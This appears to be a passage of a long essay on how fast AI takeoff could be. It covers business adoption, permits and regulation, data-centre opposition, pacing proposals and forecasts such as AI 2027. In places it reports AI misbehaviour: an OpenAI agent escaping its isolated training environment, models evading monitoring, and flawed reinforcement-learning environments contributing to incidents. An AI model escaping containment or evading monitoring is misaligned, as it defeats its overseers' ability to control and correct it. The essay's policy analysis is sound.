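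A better AI can do much of the work of integrating itself into a business. This now often takes specialists, such as the engineers OpenAI sends to customers. At the tractor maker John Deere, they have worked with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Human-level AI could do most of the desk work in this process, such as connecting old databases, rewriting procedures and training staff. Developers may even be able to capture a profession's unwritten knowledge. theahura suggests paying people to let developers record them at work, then training the next model on the recordings.

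If established firms still can't change, new ones may take their customers. McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied firms that adopted AI in industry between 2017 and 2021. They found early losses that varied with the firm's age, among other things. Large established firms adopt AI sooner, but younger ones lose less while adjusting. A company that began with AI doing nearly all its office work would have no old routines to replace. It would still need customers, money and often a licence, and it could grow only slowly in businesses that depend on hospitals, pipelines or long-standing trust.

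AI doesn't have to spread widely to speed up research. A few AI companies can transform their own work while most offices carry on as before, and a few dozen chipmakers, robot makers and laboratories could do the same. This would bring better technology sooner, but takeoff would end sooner only if many more people bought and used the new products.

### How much firms use AI now

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, designed to be representative. About 70% of firms used AI, but a quarter of executives didn't use it at all, and executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI doubled what executives got done in those hours, their total output would rise by less than 4%.

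Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years (89% for productivity, according to the trade publication People Matters). Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

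The survey in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* is strong evidence that AI had changed little in most firms by the start of 2026, but weaker evidence about the future. Its answers date from November 2025 to January 2026, before the year's most capable models came out. Executives may also miss gains that are small or that employees use to finish early.

Executives in the Baslandze survey were more positive. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, an earlier version of the same study, reports gains in labour productivity, largest in finance and highly skilled services. Both surveys can be right, because large gains at a minority of firms can raise the average while most firms notice none. Baslandze and colleagues also see a "productivity paradox" like those of earlier technologies, probably because the extra revenue takes time to arrive.

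Many people use AI, but for little of their work, so its adoption can look both faster and slower than electricity's. Narayanan cites an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. By share of work, AI was then roughly where electric motors were in American factories in 1899. Motors took about fifteen years to reach that point after their first use in a factory, while AI took three years or less from the release of ChatGPT. The comparison is rough because it sets hours of work against horsepower.

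The key question now is how fast AI's share of work grows. Between 1899 and 1919, the ratio of electric to other power in factories doubled slightly more than once every four and a half years. At that pace, a technology takes about 28 years to go from 1% of the work to half of it. If the ratio doubled every year, the same change would take less than seven years. Surveys of how many hours of work involve AI will therefore be much more useful for judging takeoff speed than surveys of whether firms use AI. Chip sales are a poor substitute, because AI companies buy chips partly for demand they expect later.

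Employment figures are also hard to interpret. Narayanan points out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown. AI could translate nearly as well as humans almost a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed about the same. In both cases, demand probably rose because the work became cheaper.

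This counts against forecasts of sudden mass unemployment, but it is weak evidence about how quickly output can grow. If AI let each radiologist read ten times as many scans and patients wanted all of them, output would rise tenfold without any job losses. Baslandze and colleagues find that executives expect only small overall job losses in the near term. The large companies expect to cut more routine clerical jobs, while the small ones expect to add more technical ones. These plans don't resemble the start of a takeoff, but the executives were planning for AI that still needs people to direct it.

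### Which delays better AI would shorten

The time people take to learn to use AI is probably the easiest delay to remove. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models for nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right kind of model automatically, so users no longer had to learn to do it themselves. Human-level AI should likewise shorten the work of integrating it into a business.

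Reorganising a firm should also get faster, though by less. AI can design a new structure in an afternoon, but managers still have to agree to it, and some of them would lose their jobs. In businesses such as software and advertising, competition from new firms would put pressure on managers to agree within a few years. The pressure would be much weaker in public services and in any firm whose customers can't easily leave.

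Proving that AI is reliable takes longer where mistakes are rare but serious. If a system makes N decisions without a serious error, statisticians can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/N. To show a rate below one in 100,000, it has to make 300,000 decisions without a serious error. That takes 300 days at one hospital making 1,000 such decisions a day, but only three days across a hundred such hospitals. Wider trials can therefore shorten the wait, but a new model may need to be tested again, and harm that takes five years to appear can't be ruled out sooner, however many hospitals take part.

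For most office work, then, adoption seems more likely to add years to takeoff than decades. Adoption in medicine and other high-stakes work could easily take a decade or more, unless simulations replace some of the slow tests. Delays could last longest where institutions must agree with one another, because better technology does little to end such delays. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does.

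## How law, permits and politics change the pace

Even when engineers agree that a reactor, drug or driverless car works, people may wait years for permission to use it. Better AI can shorten the engineering, but it does much less to speed up hearings, lawsuits and elections. Takeoff could therefore last decades if governments keep withholding permission, or end sooner than today's rules suggest if they speed up approvals.

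### Feasibility and permission

Suppose engineers need twelve years to make a technology work and regulators need six to approve it. If both start at once, people can use it after twelve years. If the regulators wait for a finished product, it takes eighteen. If AI cuts the engineering to one year, the totals fall to six and seven years. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for approval, so even instant engineering would save at most one more year.

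Nuclear power, Covid-19 vaccines and driverless cars have all been held up at times, for different reasons.

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible** | Covid-19 vaccines from December 2020; Waymo's driverless taxis on city streets in 2026 | The Shoreham nuclear plant after 1984; Waymo on California's freeways since November 2026, though its readiness is in dispute |
| **Not yet feasible** | Driverless taxis in Arizona, 2015–2020 | Covid-19 vaccines in January 2020 |

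The Shoreham nuclear plant, on Long Island in New York, is an extreme case of government refusal. The local power company started building it in 1973 and finished in 1984, at a total cost of about $6 billion. By then the county had decided it couldn't safely evacuate residents after an accident, and the state sided with it. The company ran the reactor at low power for tests, agreed in 1989 to close it, and never sold its electricity commercially.

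At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, construction caused a longer delay than licensing. In March 2008, Southern Company applied to build and run two new reactors, and it got its licence almost four years later, in February 2012. It expected to finish them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion. They entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, largely because of problems with design, suppliers and labour. The total cost passed $30 billion. The two kinds of delay overlap, though. For example, a 2009 safety rule on aircraft impacts led the reactor's designer to change the building around it.

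Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went from design to authorisation in eleven months. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. Moderna settled on its design on January 13, 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer got a dose on March 16, and a trial with 30,000 people began on July 27. Moderna applied for emergency authorisation on November 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted it on December 18. So design took days, testing and preparation took more than ten months, and the final review took eighteen days.

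Money and urgency shortened both waits. The American government committed more than $10 billion to its vaccine programme, which paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Most of the remaining time was spent waiting for enough volunteers to catch the virus in daily life. Deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers might have saved months, but Britain approved the first such Covid-19 study only in February 2021. How long testing takes therefore depends partly on biology and partly on which tests a society will allow.

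Permission for driverless cars sometimes came before the technology was ready. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Arizona's governor welcomed tests in 2015, but Waymo didn't open fully driverless rides to the public there until October 2020. In August 2023, California let Waymo charge for such rides across San Francisco at any hour. Permission explains only part of the roughly three-year gap between Arizona and San Francisco, because San Francisco's streets are harder to drive than suburban Phoenix's.

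A company can also lose its permits after an accident. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Fortune reported that month that several Waymo cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

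In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Even allowing for the company's interest in the result, that is strong evidence that the cars are safe enough for ordinary streets. But it is little evidence of how they handle a closed freeway, so the law accounts for only part of the delay. If Waymo fixes the fault in weeks and the state takes a year to lift the ban, the law will account for most of it.

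### Where rules slow AI now

Rules can slow AI at several points, from building a data centre to using a finished product. The estimates below are rough judgements for December 2026. They apply to different companies and stages, so they can't be added together.

| Rule or decision | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| Local refusals of American data centres | about a month so far; close to a year if 2026's losses continue through 2030 |
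| Chip export controls | six months or more between major Chinese models; little for American ones |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | days to weeks |
| European Union rules for general-purpose AI | weeks to a few months before a European release |
| Companies' decisions to hold back a model | one or two months for customers; often less for the company's own research |
| Drug trials and approval | several years to more than a decade |
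| Certification of new aircraft types | five to nine years |
| Banks' checks on new models | months |

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matches the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter.

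Cancellations are rarer than delays. McLaren (2026) reports in *Data center cancellations double* that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, compared with seven a year earlier. Of the 16, local governments formally refused seven and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that projects worth more than $260 billion had been cancelled that year by early October. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts planned investment at about $3 trillion, in 3,146 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The cancellations equal about 9% of that investment. If computing capacity doubles every nine months, losing 9% of it delays growth by just over a month.

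The setback is probably smaller, because developers can often build somewhere else. But if projects kept falling through at the 2026 rate until 2030, the lost projects would total about $1.7 trillion, more than half of what is now planned. If none were replaced, the delay would be close to a year.

Slower growth would matter more than losing particular sites. If political opposition stretched the doubling time from nine months to eighteen, five doublings would take seven and a half years instead of just under four. Some governments are now restricting data centres before a developer has proposed one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) cites a statewide moratorium in New York on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and a temporary pause in Cleveland. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine's fell one vote short in the House.

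According to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026), most data center projects planned for 2027 are already under way, while those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed to new rules. If human-level AI arrives soon, opposition to data centers may therefore do little to delay it, but may do more to delay the computing power that would spread its effects through the economy.

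Export controls mainly affect who has AI chips. Chinese developers had been renting American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to American chips abroad.

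Chip controls do little to slow the companies in the lead, so they hardly delay the first transformative uses of AI. But they could give those companies more room to slow down voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers worries about China partly by asking for tighter chip controls through three bills before Congress.

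### Frontier laws and held-back models

American states have passed the main laws on the most capable models, and the duties they impose are mostly paperwork for companies that spend billions on training. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November that the act covers developers with revenue above $500 million a year, and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million.

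Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An audit can uncover a problem that stops a release, but the law doesn't require developers to get a licence before training a model. None of the three states limits how capable a model can be.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These routine duties are mostly paperwork, but from August 2026 the European Commission can fine developers or demand that they withdraw a model from the European market. Using that power could cause a real delay, although an American company could launch elsewhere first.

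Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to register and pass security assessments. Its economic planning agency said in November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Until those standards are published, nobody can estimate how much they will slow developers.

So far, companies' own decisions have caused clearer delays than these laws. Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a new model.

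A hold on release lengthens takeoff only if it slows later progress. Suppose a company always releases its models two months after finishing them but uses them in its own research at once. Customers stay two months behind, but the gap never grows. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped the isolated environment where it was being trained. Halting training does slow the next model, though OpenAI hasn't published enough to show by how much.

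### Medicine, transport and finance

Rules for particular industries are more likely to add years. Human trials take up most of the wait for a new drug. The FDA then takes about a year to review an ordinary application and less for a priority one, so an instant review would save only a small part of the total. Shortening the trials would save much more, but doctors would know less about slow or rare side effects.

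The US Federal Aviation Administration says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. Much of that time goes to flight tests, design changes and proof that parts won't fail. AI could prepare the documents overnight and run many simulations, but the agency would still have to decide which simulations to trust.

In finance the delay is usually shorter. In guidance issued in 2011, American bank supervisors told banks not to rely on a model until people who hadn't built it had checked it. Lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. These requirements add little more than paperwork for an AI that can reliably explain its decisions, but they could exclude one that can't.

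Laws that reserve work for people could last longer than any of these checks, because the affected professions would have good reason to defend them. If half of all tasks still need people, output may rise only 2.7-fold, as in the earlier example, and growth of 30% a year would reach that limit in less than four years. A country could create such a bottleneck by requiring doctors, drivers, teachers or lawyers to be human, even if it didn't restrict AI models at all.

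### Proposals to slow development

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further than any existing law. According to a November report in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill hasn't become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

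Many people inside the industry want something milder called pacing, which means deliberately slowing development of the most advanced AI until safeguards catch up. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They think competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

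In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are useful for studying how AI goes wrong. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

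In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

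The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates from its model:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

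In the model, the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. The resulting delays are probably short because researchers can keep using older models while they wait. The six-week training delay sets progress back only two or three days, since the rest of the research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Amodei describes the same delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay can hurt Anthropic's competitive position and still hardly change when powerful AI arrives.

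Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a broader proposal on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

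One proposal is to measure capability by pretraining loss, as Pachocki had suggested. Companies would agree not to push the loss below a certain value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a safety report, this limit would give them a number to check.

Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that it misses what models learn after pretraining. A Chinese article about his reply, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's overall measure of capability:

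| Comparison | Loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that companies could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. If a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching AI to pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic says flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement-learning environments contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

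Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a simple way to cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that can never output the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing it, so its loss on that text is infinite, even if the model is otherwise extremely capable. An auditor would notice this but might miss a subtler method. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a limit because it would provide some extra time and companies could improve the standard later.

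### Whether a slowdown could last for decades

A pause before human-level AI arrives delays the start of takeoff but doesn't necessarily make takeoff longer. During the pause, chipmakers keep building chips and researchers keep finding methods that they aren't allowed to use at full scale. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an "overhang". A company that was later free to use it could catch up quickly, so the takeoff that followed might be shorter than it would have been without the pause.

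Limits could stretch takeoff to thirty years only if they remained in force after human-level AI arrived and restricted further AI improvement, the construction of robots and factories, or the use of AI in most of the economy. The waiting periods that the AI Futures Project modelled would mostly apply before that point and last for months.

There are good reasons to think governments could impose a much longer delay. Training the most capable AI requires enormous data centres and chips that only a few companies know how to make, so inspectors would know where to look. Nuclear power also shows that rich countries can hold back a working technology for a long time. Its share of world electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and is now around 9%, though high costs and competition from gas also contributed to the fall. A serious AI accident could lead governments to turn a weak agreement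 into a strict one, just as reactor accidents led them to tighten nuclear rules.

Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries probably need a deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

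Rivalry is the most obvious threat to a long agreement. Countries gave up little military power when they stopped building nuclear reactors, but a government that limits AI may fear that its enemy will make decades' worth of progress in weapons technology. The same fear could persuade both sides to sign, but it would also make each quick to suspect the other of cheating.

Secrecy makes that suspicion harder to settle. Inspectors can see a large data centre from the air, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Embedded evaluators would help at companies that accept them, but not in an undeclared military laboratory.

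Cheaper training would gradually undermine even an honest system of inspection. If algorithms kept getting more efficient and computation kept getting cheaper at recent rates for ten years, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $1,000. A long ban would slow the research behind these improvements, but even at half the rate the cost would fall to about $1 million. A thirty-year ban would therefore also have to restrict research into better methods, which is far harder to police than large training runs. Larsen and colleagues would also like limits on research, to stop the overhang from building up.

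Law, permits and politics seem much more likely to delay transformative AI by months or a few years than by decades. A longer slowdown would need an agreement between America and China that survived changes of government in both countries, and limits that tightened as training got cheaper. Such an agreement isn't impossible, but none exists.

### Governments that speed AI up

Governments can also remove delays. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered American nuclear regulators to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, less than half the time Vogtle's licence took. In July 2025, another order told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Neither order removes the need for county consent, which many of the 2026 projects failed to get. On November 19, 2026, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported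 that day.

Subsidies can also change the pace of technical progress. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. That is little compared with what the industry now spends, but a government that saw AI as a military emergency could spend far more. It could also pay for factories and power lines before anyone was sure they would be needed, as the American government did for vaccine doses.

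In 1974 the French government decided to build nuclear reactors on a huge scale, using a few standard designs, and by 1990 they generated about three quarters of the country's electricity. American companies were cancelling reactors during the same period. Both countries knew how to build them, so much of the difference came from politics and how each country organised the work.

A race could therefore shorten the waits for permits, grid connections and approvals from years to months, but construction would still take time and some tests would still take years to show a result. Officials could let people use products before those tests were finished, but an accident might then lead to stricter rules than before.

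Takeoff can end even if most countries restrict AI. Suppose a region with a quarter of the world's output removes its legal and political barriers to AI and grows by 50% a year, while the rest of the world forbids most uses and keeps growing at 3%. World growth starts at about 15% and, as the fast region's share of output rises, passes 30% in less than four years. Strict rules in most countries would therefore add only a few years to takeoff if one large economy could obtain the materials and energy to grow that fast on its own.

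## Fast and slow forecasts compared by what they assume

Most of the well-known fast forecasts end when AI reaches some level of ability, before anyone has built new factories, won permits or reorganised firms around it. In some slow forecasts, human-level AI arrives late but the takeoff afterwards could be short. Forecasters whose dates are decades apart may therefore disagree less about takeoff speed than they seem to.

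### Davidson's three years

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model gives a median of about three years, but for an earlier period than takeoff as defined here. That period starts when AI could readily do 20% of intellectual work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, and ends when AI could readily do all of it. "Readily" means that firms could profitably hand the work over to AI within a year if they made it a priority.

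Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can do all the work than AI that can do a fifth of it. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about 90,000-fold, might be enough. Comparisons of brain size and ability suggested something nearer 100-fold. He settled on 10,000-fold but thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

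The speed is how fast effective compute grows. Davidson calculated it in several ways, each adding something to the one before.

| Calculation | Time to cover the distance |
|---|---|
| People do all the research, simple version | 8 years |
| People do all the research, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI also speeds up research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Median when all the inputs vary | 3 years |

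The last step shortens the estimate partly because the distance can't be huge if human-level AI is fairly easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The same simulations gave a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

Two of Davidson's main inputs are now out of date. He assumed algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, but it has lately been tripling every year. He expected spending on AI computation to double about every three years once investors saw its potential, but Nvidia's revenue has doubled in the past year. His guess about prices has held up better. He expected the computation a dollar buys to double about every three years at first, close to Epoch AI's estimate of two and a half years.

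At these recent rates, effective compute grows almost eightfold a year. It would close the 10,000-fold gap in about four and a half years instead of eight, even without AI's help, though spending can't double every year for long. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating the inputs to Davidson's model moves its date for human-level AI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

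The model covers little of what happens after that, and it leaves out delays in putting AI to use. Davidson separately guessed that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year.

### AI 2027 and its successor

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explained the numbers behind it in *Takeoff Forecast*. Their forecast starts when AI outperforms the best human coders, which they assumed would happen in March 2027. For each later step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI or extra compute, and then how much AI would speed them up.

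| Step | Time for humans alone | Speed-up from AI during the step | Median dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | March to July 2027 |
| To an AI researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | July to November 2027 |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | November 2027 to April 2028 |

At 25 times the human pace, the 19-year step would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take less than a month. The simulation moves gradually from one pace to the other, and the median dates are four months apart. Altogether, about 118 years of human research fits into thirteen months.

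The estimates of human research time are mostly intuition. The 80% range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years, and the corresponding range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The AI 2027 scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in the first year of the AI 2027 scenario ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised the figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

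By then the AI Futures Project had replaced the model. The new version puts more weight on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. It simulates AI taking over coding, then matching the best researchers' taste, then surpassing them. The outcome depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Under that same assumption, doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. Superintelligence can still arrive quickly in the other simulations, because more compute and better coding also speed up research.

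After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of coding being fully automated, and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. So even one of the best-known advocates of fast takeoff gave a 40% chance that this stage alone would last more than three years.

The AI Futures Project also found that an early start and rapid improvement tend to go together. If AI is easy to improve, it reaches human level sooner and moves past it faster. Research sped up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all the project's simulations, and in 35% of those where the superhuman coder arrived in 2027.

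### The forecast of November 10, 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast again because METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Using several methods, Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

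| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, assuming the software loop accelerates | some time in 2027 |
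| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the methods rely on recent evidence from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement supports the dates less than it appears to. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the 2026 gains were partly temporary, several of these dates will be too early for the same reason.

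Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be at least human-level, so this forecast is about when takeoff might begin. It doesn't cover how long the economy would then take to change.

The update also records a failure of the model. METR's figures imply that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations but reached no firm conclusion.

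Part of the reason is probably a change they made to their model in 2025. Partly because of a programming error, the AI 2027 model had assumed large gains from AI that could do only some of the coding. The new model assumed much smaller gains, so it expected most of the speed-up to arrive around the time coding was fully automated. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding in mid-2028, so a 1.7-fold speed-up in 2026 looked much too early.

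This also weakens the February 2027 date, which comes from the few simulations that matched METR's estimate. Those simulations are a good guide if only the model's settings were wrong, but they may match by accident if its structure is wrong. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the matching simulations.

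### Other revisions after METR's report

The naive extrapolation that Cotra published four days earlier is simpler and reaches superintelligence within a year. It assumes that gains from faster research compound faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. On that assumption, METR's report points to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that this AI will produce so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites AI's success in mathematics and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

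Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also thinks superintelligence may come very soon. Speaking as a private citizen in a November 16 interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month influenced him. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

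Christiano's forecast is about capability, so world output could still meet his 2018 test for slow takeoff. But most of the speedup in output would have to come after superintelligence arrives, because growth remains near its usual rate.

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with moving forecasts earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many were belatedly accepting what the AI companies had already said about their progress.

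### What groups of forecasters expected

Before the acceleration of 2026, groups of forecasters were much more cautious. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The experts gave a 20% chance, and the superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. METR later estimated a doubling for Anthropic, which is below that threshold, but 2029 is still years away.

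The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it will question over three years. According to a summary of its *Introducing LEAP*, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two expert groups usually gave similar forecasts, but where they differed, the AI experts tended to expect more progress.

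The panel's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is a doubling about every four and a half years, much slower than the recent growth of AI computing capacity, although these data centres also do work other than AI.

Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026) scored them against eighteen months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give more weight to early dates for human-level AI, but a weak reason to expect factories or hospitals to change quickly, because the forecasts were mostly about what AI could do.

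### The case for several decades

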